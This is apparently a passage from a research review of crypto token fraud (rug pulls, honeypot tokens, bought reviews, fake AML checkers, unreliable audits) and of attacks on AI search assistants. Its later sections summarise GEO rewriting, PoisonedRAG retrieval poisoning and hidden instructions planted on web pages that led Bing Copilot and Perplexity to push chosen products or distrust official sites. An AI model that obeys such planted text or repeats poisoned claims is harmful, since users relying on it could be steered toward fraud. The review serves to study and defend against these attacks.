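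They consider this a lower bound because they left out 7,432 tokens that the classifier had flagged. But their method relies heavily on names, so it can't show how many scam tokens use original names.

Cernera and colleagues instead identified rug pulls by behaviour, counting any pool with a single deposit and a single withdrawal that removed at least 99% of the liquidity. They applied this rule only to tokens that had a pool and were active for less than a day. On Ethereum, 21,594 of 26,817 such tokens (about 81%) fitted the pattern, as did 266,340 of 414,936 (64%) on BNB Smart Chain. These cases make up about 7% of all the tokens they found on Ethereum and 25% of those on BNB Smart Chain, including tokens that never had a pool.

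*Serial Scammers and Attack of the Clones* (Huynh, Cervenjak and colleagues, 2024) applied nearly the same rule to every pool created on Uniswap and PancakeSwap version 2 up to July 2024. The rule matched 45% of the 356,295 Uniswap pools and 28% of the 1.69 million PancakeSwap pools. The study was limited to one-day cases because a creator who withdraws after months of poor trading may have had no bad intent.

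The study's main contribution was to connect seemingly separate scams. It grouped addresses that had sent money directly to one another or taken part in the same scam pool. The largest group contained 4,155 scammer addresses on Uniswap and 23,399 on PancakeSwap. Token contracts within a group were over 70% similar on average, compared with less than 30% across groups, which supports the idea that each group belongs to one scammer or organisation.

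These links also changed the profit estimates. The creator of a token called PUMPKIN put in 1.8 ETH and took out 9.27 ETH after 37 minutes, an apparent profit of more than 7 ETH. But all the major buyers were wash traders, and the real profit was almost zero. Across the dataset, ignoring wash trading inflated profit estimates by at least 32% on Uniswap and 24% on PancakeSwap.

The most recent of these studies, *From Hype to Collapse* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), covers Solana, a blockchain with very low fees. It examined 100,063 tokens newly listed on three exchanges in the first half of 2025, labelled 76,469 of them (76%) as rug pulls, and estimated losses of at least $151 million. Solana tokens normally share one standard program, so creators can't hide a trap in the code. In 461 cases, the creator used a built-in power to freeze buyers' accounts, and in 15,606, someone connected with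 the token made a profitable withdrawal from the pool. The other 60,402 were pump-and-dumps.

The pump-and-dump label depends on a steady fall after launch in both the number of holders and the pool's token balance, with the number of holders falling by more than 73%. The researchers found only one mistake in a random sample of 382 labelled tokens, and nine missed rug pulls among 100 unlabelled tokens. But the check of labelled tokens mainly tested whether their histories matched the definition. A token that honest creators launched and buyers soon abandoned might match it too, so the 76% figure is stronger evidence of rapid collapse than of intent to defraud.

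Higher figures come from wider samples. Chen, Li and colleagues quote a report by the monitoring company Solidus Labs that classed 98.6% of the tokens on Pump.fun as worthless pump-and-dumps. Pump.fun is a Solana platform where anyone can create a token within seconds, and most of its tokens never reach a public exchange. The researchers left those tokens out, which probably lowered their own Solana figure. They also quote estimates of 93% for pools on one Solana exchange and 55% for new Solana tokens or pools in general.

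According to Cernera and colleagues, an earlier study found that more than 97.7% of the tokens it had labelled as scams were involved in rug pulls. Because this percentage is a share of scams, it doesn't measure how many tokens are fraudulent.

A rule that flags one large withdrawal will miss scammers who change their methods. Tran, Sohrabi and colleagues (2025), in *How To Cook The Fragmented Rug Pull?*, looked for creators who kept control of the pool but took the money out through many small sales. They labelled 105,434 of 303,614 Ethereum pools that had lasted no more than 100 days as cases of this scam. The pool owner's wallet took part in the selling in 65% of the earliest cases but only 24% of recent ones, as scammers moved the sales to other wallets. *Slow is Fast! Dissecting Ethereum's Slow Liquidity Drain Scams* (2025), a companion paper by members of the same group, found 3,117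 cases among 319,166 pools in which the owner drained the pool gradually while it continued to trade normally. Total profits were $103 million.

| Study | What it counted | Main test for fraud | Share labelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xia and colleagues | Tokens on Uniswap, 2020 | Copied names and shared creators | 50% |
| Cernera and colleagues | Ethereum tokens with a pool that lasted under a day | One deposit, then a near-total withdrawal | 81% |
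| Huynh and colleagues | All Uniswap version 2 pools to July 2024 | The same, within a day | 45% |
| Tran and colleagues, small sales | Ethereum pools that lasted up to 100 days | Many small sales, often by several wallets | 35% |
| Tran and colleagues, slow drains | Ethereum pools since 2018 | Gradual profit-taking by the owner | 1% |
| Chen, Li and colleagues | New tokens on three Solana exchanges, early 2025 | Mostly falling holder numbers and pool balances | 76% |

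None of these shares gives the chance that a particular token is fraudulent. A token that someone asks an assistant about is much more likely to be fraudulent if it appeared an hour ago than if it has traded for years.

### Which signals are cheap to fake

Trading volume is among the cheapest signals to fake. A Solana transaction costs $0.00025 on average, so 10,000 fake trades would cost about $2.50 in network fees. Xia and colleagues found that creators or their associates had traded in 93% of the scam pools in the 2020 Uniswap data. They identified 41,118 associated addresses by following money between wallets. These addresses could look like ordinary investors to someone who saw only the trades.

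Holder counts have the same weakness, because one person can spread tokens across many wallets, so a high count is weak reassurance. A very low count is still a reason for caution, since many scammers don't bother to inflate it. In the Solana study's hand-checked sample, the median fraudulent token had nine holders and the median legitimate one had 41,026. But the researchers had chosen legitimate tokens that already had a high activity score on a trading service, so the difference probably exaggerates how useful holder counts are for judging a new token.

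Anyone can copy a cryptocurrency's name for free. Cernera and colleagues found 22,002 rug-pull tokens on BNB Smart Chain that used the name of an existing cryptocurrency. Chen, Li and colleagues found 3,203 tokens on Solana whose short trading symbol resembled a major asset or popular topic but had no clear connection with the token's full name. Many wallets and exchanges display the symbol more prominently than the name, so a buyer may not notice the mismatch.

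Scammers can also buy likes and followers, or link to a celebrity's account. Among the 76,469 Solana tokens labelled as rug pulls, only 19% listed an account on X and 14% listed a website. Fewer than a third of those websites were real, working project sites. A working site may therefore count slightly in a token's favour, but the study did not measure how many legitimate tokens have one. Such a site is also cheap to build, as FreeDrain's free pages show.

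A large pool is weaker evidence that a token is genuine than it appears, because a creator who keeps the LP tokens gets the deposit back. The scammer needs the capital only for a short time and risks little of it. *Trade or Trick?* reports that over 60% of scam pool creators had deposited valuable tokens worth more than $10,000, and one deposited 1,600 ETH, then worth about $962,000.

Creators who destroy their LP tokens give up the ability to withdraw the reserves, but they can still sell tokens they have kept back. Of the 117 Solana rug pulls that Chen, Li and colleagues verified by hand, 89 were pump-and-dumps. They note that scammers who use this method may give up their LP tokens to win trust.

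Faking a long trading history takes more work, but it can be profitable. Tran and colleagues describe a token launched in August 2021 that had 78,500 followers on X and the support of more than 20 influencers. In its first 70 days, 5,326 investors bought it, while the owner made 139 purchases and 136 sales. The owner's trades looked normal and kept the price fairly stable, but the sales were worth much more than the purchases, and the owner made $707,000. Scam detectors built into the exchanges did not flag the token. Across all the slow drains, the average profit was about $33,000 per pool, including gains the owners had not yet cashed in. The average scam pool in *Trade or Trick?* made $1,477. The studies cover different years and prices, but the gap suggests that higher profits can justify the extra work.

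Connections between wallets are harder to disguise, since the blockchain publicly records every transfer. Huynh and colleagues used these records to link thousands of addresses, but they had to exclude the shared addresses of large exchanges because unrelated customers use them too. A scammer could therefore avoid some of these links by funding each wallet separately through an exchange.

An assistant researching a token may find its price and trading volume on several tracking sites. Agreement between the sites adds little evidence that the figures are genuine, because the sites calculate them from the same blockchain records, including the fake trades. Sites can also disagree without having independent data. Chen, Li and colleagues found that four popular trackers often gave different prices for the same token at the same moment because they used different calculation methods.

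The page's host is weak evidence too, since anyone can publish on GitBook or Google Sites and change a page's links later. An assistant can check a token by comparing its contract address with the one the real project gives. A fraudster can copy the project's name and logo and fake a crowd of buyers, but their token will have a different contract address.

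## Review sites and safety checkers as targets of manipulation

Before sending money, a cautious user might ask an assistant whether a site or token is safe. The assistant is then likely to retrieve review pages and safety checkers, which are sites or tools that claim to tell users whether a shop, wallet, token or contract is safe. Fraudsters therefore have good reason to manipulate these too. How far an assistant can rely on them depends on whether they collect strangers' opinions or test a fact that a fraudster can't easily change.

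### Bought reviews

Consumer review sites publish what self-described customers write. In *The Market for Fake Reviews*, He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio (2022) studied private Facebook groups where Amazon sellers recruited reviewers. In 2020 they found about 23 such groups on an average day, with around 16,000 members each. Sellers asked recruits to buy a product, post a five-star review and then collect a refund through PayPal. For about 15% of products, sellers also offered a commission, which averaged $6.24. Because the recruits had bought the products, Amazon correctly labelled their reviews "Verified Purchase", but the label did not show whether the opinions were honest.

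The researchers followed about 1,500 of these products. After recruiting began, their average weekly rating rose from 4.3 to 4.5 stars and the number of new reviews per week nearly doubled. After recruiting stopped, the share of one-star reviews rose by about 70%, which suggests that many of the products were poor. The products kept their higher positions in Amazon's search results for at least two more months.

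Amazon deleted 43% of the reviews on these products, compared with 23% on competing products, so it had some success in finding the fakes. But the median deletion came 53 days after the review appeared. An assistant that reads the page in the meantime gets the inflated rating. A fraudulent shop may need its good reviews for only a few weeks, so late deletion does it little harm.

Readers are bad at correcting for this. UCLA Anderson Review describes a later experiment in which shoppers were repeatedly fooled by products with bought reviews and distrusted honest ones.

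Newer figures from the platforms mostly count the fake reviews they caught. Trustpilot, which hosts reviews of businesses, removed 4.5 million fake reviews in 2024, 90% of them automatically, according to TechInformed. Users posted 61 million reviews that year, according to SalesTechStar's *Trustpilot Trust Report*, so the removals were equivalent to about 7% of that total. Amazon says in *Ensuring Customers Have a Trustworthy Reviews Experience* that it blocked hundreds of millions of suspected fake reviews in 2025. These figures don't measure how many fake reviews stayed up, and a rise in removals could result from better detection or more fraud.

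Individual cases show that some fake reviews do stay up. The British consumer organisation Which? found a business with 4.9 stars from 974 reviews on Trustpilot, even though the site had put an alert on it for misleading behaviour. People who had never reviewed any other business left 91% of its five-star ratings. An assistant that retrieved only the score would miss both the alert and the pattern of one-time reviewers. Silverman (2025), in *A global scam network used fake reviews to lure customers*, reports that Trustpilot deleted reviews connected with the scam network after journalists contacted it.

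### Trust scores, and checkers that steal

A website trust score combines signs such as domain age, blocklist entries, redirects and broken social media links, but it can leave out whether a site belongs to the company it names. In June 2025 the security company Gridinsoft gave amlbot-online.com 72 out of 100 and the label "Trusted but Verify" (*Amlbot-online.com Reviews*, 2025). The domain was two months old and used the name of AMLBot, a company that checks cryptocurrency wallets for links to money laundering. AMLBot says its only official website is at a different address.

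Gridinsoft's page doesn't show that the site stole from anyone. But its score measured general suspicion, so a user couldn't rely on it to determine whether this was the real AMLBot. The page also repeated the site's own promise that checking a wallet protects the user from scams, which an assistant could easily present as Gridinsoft's opinion.

Gridinsoft did flag a different site that offered similar checks. The site was newly registered, appeared on several blocklists, redirected visitors to another domain and had false social media links. Fraudsters can avoid many of these signs by waiting, buying an older domain or publishing on a reputable host, as the FreeDrain operators did. Website trust scores appear to have no published error rates, so nobody can say how likely a site with 72 points is to be safe.

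Some safety checkers are scams. A genuine anti-money-laundering (AML) check searches a crypto wallet's public transactions for links to crime. People may want one because an exchange could freeze coins with a suspicious history. PCrisk, a website about malware and scams, documents a fake AMLBot page whose "Generate Report" button prompts visitors to connect their wallet to a drainer, a program that steals its funds.

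Malwarebytes' *Scammers are using fake crypto AML checkers to drain your wallet* (2026) lists more of these sites, including one that uses the name of the exchange Bitget. It also explains how to recognise them. A basic check needs only the wallet's public address, so a checker has no good reason to ask for a seed phrase, a cryptocurrency payment or approval of a transaction. AMLBot says it never asks users to connect a wallet.

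This rule depends on what a site asks for, so an assistant can apply it to a site with no history, where a trust score helps much less. These warnings describe individual sites, though, and don't measure how many people use fake checkers or how much they lose.

### Testing whether a buyer can sell a token

The evidence for token scanners is stronger. Some can detect trap tokens (also called honeypot or trapdoor tokens), which people can buy but not sell.

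In *Pump-and-Dump meets Honeypot Tokens*, Cernera, La Morgia and colleagues (2026) examined 3,677 pump-and-dump events on 83 Telegram channels. In each, the organisers told subscribers to buy a certain token at the same moment, so that its price would rise and they could sell at a profit. In 2,629 events (71.5%), the token was a trap.

Before the announcement in October 2022, the creator of one of these tokens, VAULT, made 30 small trades, alternating between buying and selling, so the public record showed successful sales. Then 33 people spent about $1,589 on VAULT and received nothing, because the contract delivered tokens only to addresses that the creator had approved. Across all the trap events, privileged addresses like these accounted for 92.6% of sales by value.

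A history of sales is therefore weak evidence that a new buyer will be able to sell. The researchers' scanner, HoneyCheck, tests this directly on a private copy of the blockchain, where no real money is at risk. It works as follows:

1. It creates a new address and buys a small amount of the token.
2. It gives the exchange permission to take the tokens back, as any seller must.
3. It waits for a set time, then tries to sell everything.
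4. It flags the token if the permission or the sale fails, or if either trade loses more than 90% of its expected value to fees.

When the scanner tried to sell immediately after buying, 1,095 of the 2,121 tokens in the Telegram events failed the test. Another 191 failed when it waited up to ten seconds, because their contracts allowed sales only briefly after a purchase. The scanner identified a further 206 by their excessive fees.

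The researchers also tried two commercial scanners, Honeypot.is and GoPlus. Honeypot.is simulates trades too, while GoPlus looks for risky features in a contract's code. They ran all three tools on the Telegram tokens and on a separate set of traps that other researchers had identified by hand.

| Scanner | Found among 1,859 known traps | Flagged among 2,121 Telegram tokens |
|---|---|---|
| HoneyCheck | 1,676 (90.2%) | 1,492 |
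| Honeypot.is | 1,620 (87.1%) | 856 |
| GoPlus | 1,107 (59.6%) | 138 |

The comparison favours HoneyCheck because it can reconstruct the blockchain as it was when the token was on sale. The commercial scanners check the blockchain's present state, and many creators had emptied their pools by the time of the test. Honeypot.is missed 636 Telegram traps, rating 388 of them "unknown" and 221 "low risk". Some of the "low risk" tokens may have stopped behaving as traps after the fraud. An assistant that quotes an old scan or scans an old token could therefore give false reassurance.

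HoneyCheck raised no false alarms on 967 established tokens from PancakeSwap's official list, but the test did not cover obscure but honest ones.

GoPlus's code-reading approach has a different weakness. *From Programming Bugs to Multimillion-Dollar Scams* (Huynh, Dau and colleagues, 2023) found that GoPlus detected 7,172 of 11,943 trap tokens on Uniswap, or 60%. In a separate, hand-checked sample, it detected only 107 of 182 tokens whose creators could suspend trading. Some creators had escaped detection by giving the relevant parts of the code innocent-looking names.

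GoPlus flagged none of the 18,548 clean tokens in the same study, but the researchers counted a token as clean only if its code had no features that could trap buyers. Some respectable tokens have such features. For example, Lido DAO, then ranked 57th on the data site CoinMarketCap, had a function that let its creator suspend transfers. A scanner can correctly report this power but can't determine from the code whether anyone will misuse it.

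A simulated sale avoids that ambiguity, but it shows only what would happen at that moment. HoneyCheck can't detect a creator who blocks individual buyers after they have paid. It also wouldn't stop most of the rug pulls on Solana. Nearly all of those that Chen, Li and colleagues labelled were pump-and-dumps or withdrawals from the pool. Buyers can still sell before the collapse in both kinds of scam, so a test at that stage would probably have passed about 99% of the tokens.

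A failed test gives an assistant a strong reason to warn the user, but a pass rules out only one kind of fraud. Running the test when the user asks would also be safer than retrieving someone else's earlier result.

### Paid audits and "verified" contracts

Many token projects pay a security company to audit their code and then advertise the result. An audit can find programming errors and dangerous powers, but it can't show whether the creators will sell their own tokens and disappear. Song, Wang and Li (2026), in *From Viral to Void*, list forged audit reports among the methods that rug-pull teams use. They also say that standard audits can miss malicious code when its author spreads it across several functions or libraries. They don't measure how often either happens. No one seems to have published a failure rate for paid audits, such as the share of audited tokens that later turned out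 to be rug pulls.

The "verified" badge on a blockchain explorer, a website for looking up blockchain records, means only that people can read a contract's source code, which may still be malicious. Many users may assume it means more. Ethereum stores contracts in a compact form that people can't easily read, so a developer can upload the original source code to an explorer such as Etherscan, which compiles it and checks that the result matches the stored contract. All 11,943 traps in the Uniswap study had source code available, because the study's method required it.

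Sometimes the published code isn't the code that runs. Ma, He and colleagues (2023), in *Abusing the Ethereum Smart Contract Verification Services for Fun and Profit*, tested Etherscan, Sourcify and Blockscout and found 19 exploitable flaws. The services confirmed 15 and had fixed eight by the time the researchers wrote the paper. One flaw let a developer verify a harmless contract, destroy it and put a malicious one at the same address, where the old verification still applied. Another arose because the services didn't check the separate libraries a contract used.

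Blockscout also accepted Sourcify's results, so it inherited some of Sourcify's flaws. An assistant that found the same contract verified on both sites might count two confirmations when only one service had checked it.

Confirmed abuse was much rarer than the opportunity for it. A search of Ethereum for signs of these two methods found 246 suspicious contracts. The researchers confirmed that one was part of a $750,000 attack on Tornado Cash, a service that obscures where cryptocurrency came from. At least six others used a harmful library in place of the harmless one that had been published. Such a mismatch isn't always deliberate deception. The developer of the exchange Saddle Finance had published a corrected library while the contract still used a faulty one, and an attacker exploited the fault to take $7.2 million.

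### Why rug-pull detectors look better on paper

Researchers have also trained models to predict rug pulls, and often report accuracy above 90%. These scores can be misleading because of leakage, where a model receives information that would not yet exist when a buyer has to decide.

A token's lifetime is the clearest example. In the hand-checked Solana sample, the median fraudulent token lasted about 17 minutes and the median legitimate one 375 days. A model given each token's lifetime can separate the two groups very well, but nobody knows the lifetime of a token that is still trading. Huynh, Dau and colleagues included lifetime and the number of sellers among the features for the classifiers they trained on Uniswap data.

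In *LROO Rug Pull Detector*, Shoaei, Pishdar and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid this problem. They labelled 1,000 projects by hand and combined blockchain data with Google results and posts on X. They report that their best model was 98.2% accurate on 200 test projects, but they list two errors, which would make it 99%. The much simpler method of logistic regression reached 95.3%, so the two groups of projects must have been fairly easy to tell apart.

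One likely reason is the choice of cut-off date. According to the companion paper, *TM-RugPull* (Pishdar, Shoaei and colleagues, 2026), the data stop at the midpoint of each project's life. This excludes the collapse itself, but finding the midpoint requires knowing when the project ended.

Suppose two tokens each have 100 transactions a day. One collapses after two days, so its midpoint comes after one day and the dataset records 100 transactions. The other is still trading when observation ends after two years, so its midpoint comes after one year and the dataset records 36,500. A model could distinguish them by the totals alone, although a buyer on the first day would have seen no difference.

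A project's end time may be a second, more direct leak. The detector paper lists it among the features and notes that short lifetimes strongly correlate with fraud, but the companion paper says the end date served only for labelling. Neither paper compares results with and without the suspect information, so the effect on accuracy is unknown.

The choice of legitimate projects probably made the task easier too. Pishdar and colleagues selected projects with no recorded incidents and high ratings in security databases, such as the one run by the auditing company CertiK. A model trained on these examples may learn to distinguish well-known projects from failed ones, and then wrongly flag honest new projects. Huynh, Dau and colleagues had already criticised earlier studies for using popular tokens as their safe examples. Because high ratings were a selection criterion, the dataset also can't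 show whether CertiK's ratings predict fraud.

Other detectors raise similar doubts. *RPHunter* (2025) started with 1,048 known rug pulls but excluded 403 that lacked source code or a transaction history, even though a buyer may well come across such tokens. Song and colleagues report 92.7% accuracy but an F1 score of 0.787. F1 combines the share of fraud warnings that are correct with the share of frauds the model catches. Accuracy can be much higher than F1 when most of the tokens in a test are legitimate, because every legitimate token the model doesn't flag counts as correct.

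A fairer test would give the model only what was known about each token at a fixed age, such as one hour after launch, and use tokens that launched after all those in the training data. It would also include ordinary new tokens that survived without becoming popular.

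## Early attacks on language models that read retrieved pages, 2023–2025

After an assistant retrieves reviews, scan results and audit reports, a language model combines them into one answer. In 2023 researchers began to test how much a single page's author could change that answer. The models they used are now out of date, so the success rates they measured are weak evidence about today's assistants. But later studies still use many of their methods and some of their assumptions.

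### Taking a larger share of the answer

The term generative engine optimization comes from *GEO* by Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues (2023). They wanted to help honest website owners, who had little control over how AI search engines presented their work. An AI answer has no ranked list, so the researchers first needed a way to measure how prominent a page is in it. Their main measure is:

visibility = Σ [words in s × e^(−position of s / number of sentences)] / total words in the answer

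The sum runs over every sentence s that cites the page, and pages cited in the same sentence share its words equally. The exponential term gives more weight to early sentences, which people are more likely to read. In an answer of four equally long sentences, the first counts about twice as much as the last. The researchers then scaled the scores to add up to 100% across all the cited pages.

For each of 1,000 test questions, GPT-3.5 wrote an answer from the top five Google results. It then rewrote one of the five pages, picked at random, in nine ways, and new answers were generated. Before any rewriting, the chosen page had a visibility of 19.3%, close to the 20% that an equal split among five pages would give.

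| Change to the page | Visibility | Relative change |
|---|---|---|
| Add quotations | 27.2% | +41% |
| Add statistics | 25.2% | +31% |
| Make the text more fluent | 24.7% | +28% |
| Cite sources | 24.6% | +27% |
| Add technical terms | 22.7% | +18% |
| Simplify the language | 22.0% | +14% |
| Sound more authoritative | 21.3% | +10% |
| Add unusual words | 20.5% | +6% |
| Add keywords from the question | 17.7% | −8% |

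"GEO: Generative Engine Optimization" (2023) tested ways of rewriting a web page to make it more visible in AI search answers. Adding quotations and statistics increased visibility the most, while keyword stuffing, an old SEO trick, reduced it. The paper didn't measure whether the additions were true. One example adds an unsourced claim that the use of robots has risen by 70% in a decade. A fraudster could make up a similar figure about a crypto token's returns.

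Because the pages' shares of visibility always add up to 100%, one page can gain only if another loses. When the researchers added citations to all five pages at once, the page that Google ranked fifth became 115% more visible on average, while the top page became 30% less visible. They saw this as good news for small businesses that can't compete on links, but adding citations would help a low-ranking fraudulent page just as much.

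An engine can show a page without endorsing it, and the size of the gains is less certain than it appears in the table. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a review of 45 studies, concludes that commercial claims about GEO have outpaced the evidence. It notes that a page's visibility varies with the engine, the date, the user's location and the wording of the question, so an average from one test may not apply elsewhere.

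### Relevance counted for more than references

A fraudster who wants an endorsement needs the model to favour the planted page over pages that contradict it. In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) studied how models settle such conflicts. They used GPT-4 to write contentious yes-or-no questions, such as whether the sweetener aspartame causes cancer, and searched Google for real pages on both sides. They then gave a model one paragraph for "yes" and one for "no" and asked it to choose.

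A paragraph's win rate is the share of these contests in which the model gave that paragraph's answer. The researchers ran each pair in both orders, because the order can affect the result, and counted only paragraphs that had been paired with at least five others. For one of the five models, Meta's LLaMA-2 Chat, this left 912 paragraphs.

The researchers edited paragraphs to test what made them win. As a control, they added a polite closing line that should make no difference. Compared with the control, adding scientific references, adding information or making the tone more objective had a neutral or negative effect. Edits that tied a paragraph more closely to the question raised its win rate substantially, even when they added only one sentence and did not change the evidence.

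This study measured something different from GEO, which may be why its result seems to contradict GEO's finding that citations helped and keywords didn't. A page with many quotable facts may fill more of an answer without changing its conclusion, while a page that directly addresses the question may decide a yes-or-no choice. Deciding the choice is probably more useful to a fraudster, and a page that repeats the user's question about a wallet and answers it plainly takes almost no effort to write.

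Wan and colleagues also asked the models to rate how convincing individual paragraphs were, from 1 to 5. The ratings had little relation to which paragraphs swayed the models' answers. An assistant's assessment of a page may therefore be a poor guide to how much the page will influence its answer.

The models in this study saw no web addresses or publication dates and were told to use only the text in front of them. They could respond to signs of credibility in the writing, but had almost no information about provenance. Search assistants now usually see at least the address and title, which fraudsters can also fake. In the 2026 tests by Chen and colleagues, a single page imitating an institutional source won a recommendation in 14.2% of cases on average. Some models never made the recommendation, so the indifference to credibility that Wan and colleagues found isn't inherent to language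 models.

### PoisonedRAG

In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) tested whether an outsider could make a RAG system give a specific false answer by adding a few texts to its database. They identified two conditions for each planted text: the system must retrieve it for the chosen question (the retrieval condition), and it must lead the model to the attacker's answer (the generation condition).

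The researchers therefore built each text from two parts. The first closely resembles the question, so that the retriever, the program that selects relevant texts, ranks the text highly. The second, about 30 words written by GPT-4, asserts the false answer. The attacker didn't need access to the database's existing texts, the retriever or the model that would write the answer.

The largest test of this kind with ordinary web documents used a database of 8,841,823 texts. The other two main databases came from Wikipedia and held 2,681,468 and 5,233,329 texts. The researchers planted five texts for each of 100 factual questions per database. With Google's PaLM 2 writing the answers, the system gave the false answer to 91% of the questions when it used the web database, and to 97% and 99% when it used the two Wikipedia databases.

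The attack worked less well when the planted texts met only one of the conditions. On the smaller Wikipedia database, the retriever always returned texts that merely resembled the question, but the model gave the false answer in only 3% of cases. When the texts contained the false claim alone, the retriever returned about half of them, and the model gave the false answer in 69% of cases.

The headline figures come from an unusually favourable situation for the attacker. The system retrieved only five texts per question, and nearly all of them were planted, so the model rarely saw anything else. The researchers also varied how many of the five were planted:

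| Planted texts among the five | Smaller Wikipedia database | Larger Wikipedia database | Web documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 54% | 44% |
| 2 | 76% | 64% | 65% |
| 3 | 84% | 78% | 84% |
| 4 | 90% | 88% | 93% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 99% |

When only one of the five texts was planted, the attack still worked about half the time. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) argues that PoisonedRAG is effective only when planted texts outnumber those with the correct answer. The table doesn't settle this, because an untouched text may be on the right topic without containing the answer. A single planted text could then have no correct answer to compete with, much as in a data void.

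Several simple defences did little. Rewording the user's question lowered the attack's success rate on the smaller Wikipedia database from 97% to 87%. Removing duplicates had no effect, because GPT-4 had worded each planted text differently. These five texts from one author were a basic form of synthetic consensus. Retrieving 50 texts instead of five reduced the planted ones to about a tenth of the total, but the attack still succeeded for 41% of questions on the larger Wikipedia database.

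The attack would also be hard to notice. In a test with 1,000 unrelated questions, the planted texts didn't change any of the answers. Someone checking the system with random questions would probably conclude that it was working normally.

Zou and colleagues also compared false evidence with planted instructions (prompt injection). On the larger Wikipedia database, where the retriever returned nearly all the planted texts of both kinds, the instructions worked in 93% of cases and the false evidence in 99%. Models have since become much better at ignoring instructions in retrieved text, as the results from Chen and colleagues suggest.

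### Product rankings and live search engines

In 2024 other researchers studied how models choose between competing products. Kumar and Lakkaraju showed that an attacker with access to a model's weights could craft text that made the model recommend a chosen product more often, but they didn't test a commercial search engine. Hu (2025) reports in *Dynamics of Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Model-Based Search Engines* that Pfrommer and colleagues identified structures and patterns of meaning in a page that influence how a model ranks it.

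Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr tested the attack on live products in *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models* (2024), presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2025. They put 50 pages about made-up cameras, books and news on a domain they controlled, then asked Microsoft's Bing Copilot and Perplexity to search for them. Some pages contained hidden instructions to the model, while others simply promoted a product or discredited its rivals.

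When Bing chose between made-up cameras and real ones from established brands, it recommended the made-up cameras in 34.0% of cases without an attack. An attack of a few lines of text raised that to 59.4%, close to the 57.9% for the real cameras.

The instructions could also be on a page unrelated to the product. A planted page could make Bing cite only one news site, but this worked at most 25% of the time, compared with at least 95% for direct attacks. In 80% of the successful cases, the answer didn't mention the page that carried the instructions, so a user who opened every citation would not have found the cause.

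The researchers told the affected companies in March 2024, and Microsoft said it was building more protections. These particular hidden instructions would probably fail against most models today. But Nestaas and colleagues warned that blocking such instructions might not be enough, because a page can influence a recommendation just by making strong claims.

### Why every seller has a reason to attack

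In the same paper, the researchers had Bing and Perplexity choose among four products and varied how many sellers used these methods. A seller did better by attacking, however many rivals were already doing so. But as more sellers attacked, the assistants recommended every product less often than if nobody had attacked. Claude 3 Opus, which the researchers used through Perplexity, often refused to recommend anything when there were several attacks.

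Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It can be shown with two sellers and 100 customers, using invented numbers. Without attacks, each seller gets 50 customers. An attack costs as much as five customers are worth and succeeds half the time. If only one seller's attack succeeds, that seller gets all 100. If both succeed, the assistant recommends neither, and both get none. The average results, after costs, are:

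| | Seller B doesn't attack | Seller B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **Seller A doesn't attack** | A: 50, B: 50 | A: 25, B: 70 |
| **Seller A attacks** | A: 70, B: 25 | A: 32.5, B: 32.5 |

By attacking, A gets 70 instead of 50 if B doesn't attack, and 32.5 instead of 25 if B does. The same is true for B, so both attack, and each gets 32.5 instead of the 50 they would get if neither did. Users also lose, because the assistant fails to recommend a product in a quarter of cases.

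Hu extended the idea to sellers who compete repeatedly. These sellers may hold back from attacking because they expect rivals to retaliate. They are more likely to do so when attacks are expensive or when they care about future profits. Fraudsters usually have neither reason to hold back, because planting a page costs little and someone selling a token that will be worthless by the evening has no future profits to protect.

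Hu also found that a partial defence can make matters worse. In the example above, for instance, suppose attacks succeed 90% of the time and A is already attacking. B gets 4.5 by attacking and 5 by staying out, because two successful attacks usually cancel each other. If a defence cuts the success rate to 50%, B gets 32.5 by attacking and 25 by staying out, so B attacks too. With these numbers, the success rate must fall to 10% before neither A nor B gains by attacking.

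The original GEO experiment couldn't have detected this collective loss, because its visibility scores always add up to 100%. It does suggest how honest sellers might be drawn into competing for visibility without hidden instructions, by filling their pages with quotations and figures. This would make fraudulent pages harder to pick out by style. *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* proposes distinguishing optimization from manipulation by whether the text is truthful, keeps its original meaning, discloses what it is and contains no hidden instructions. A search engine can look for hidden text automatically, but checking whether a seller's claims are true is much harder.

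### Would the assistant have found the page?

The main objection to these experiments is that many skipped retrieval. Aggarwal and colleagues rewrote pages that Google had already placed in the top five. They also tested Perplexity, but uploaded the pages as files because Perplexity didn't let them choose which sites to search. Wan and colleagues gave their models the paragraphs directly. Nestaas and colleagues usually told the assistant to search their own domain, which few real users would do.

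PoisonedRAG partly answers the objection, since its texts had to compete with millions of others. But its retriever ranked texts only by how closely their meaning matched the question. A web search engine also uses links and a site's reputation, and tries to remove spam, so a text that easily reaches the top of a closed database might never appear in Google's results.

Nestaas and colleagues ran a smaller experiment under more realistic conditions. They hid instructions in a footnote on their research group's GitHub page, which already ranked well in searches for the group's name. These told assistants to call that page the only reliable source and to distrust the group's official website. The researchers then asked about the group without naming any site. Perplexity read the page in 23 of 30 runs across three models and repeated the claim in all 23. Bing Copilot favoured the GitHub page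 in all five of its runs.

That is close to the wallet question. In four answers, Claude 3 Opus cited the group's real website only to warn that it couldn't be trusted. However, the researchers already controlled a page that ranked highly for the name, while a fraudster would have to earn that ranking or take over a page that had it.

To check how far down the search results an assistant reads, they also asked Bing Copilot about popular search topics from 2023 and compared the pages it used with Bing's ordinary rankings. In half of the searches, it read at least one page ranked below tenth place. A planted page might therefore reach the model without appearing on the first page of results. Search-ranking fraud against wallet users, such as FreeDrain, suggests that some fraudsters can already get their pages onto that first page.

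Later work has been slow to close this gap. *Query Implied Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) describes comparing GEO methods on a fixed set of retrieved documents as standard practice. Even studies of agents that search and browse for themselves often guarantee that the planted page appears in the search results. In *EcoGEO* (2026), for example, Ye, Mao and colleagues always inserted theirs fifth in the first list of results. They explain that getting a real search engine to return a made-up product would mean publishing false information on the open web, which would be neither safe nor reproducible.

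Other researchers have accepted some of that risk. Liu and colleagues' articles about an invented concept reached most of the assistants they tested. *Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?* (2026) reports how AI search engines ranked rewritten product pages for 80 fictional brands that researchers published on the live web. The study covers 18 product families and five GEO strategies, and examines how the strategies' effects vary between engines and across repeated tests.

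## Fraudulent sites and phone numbers in live assistants, 2025–2026

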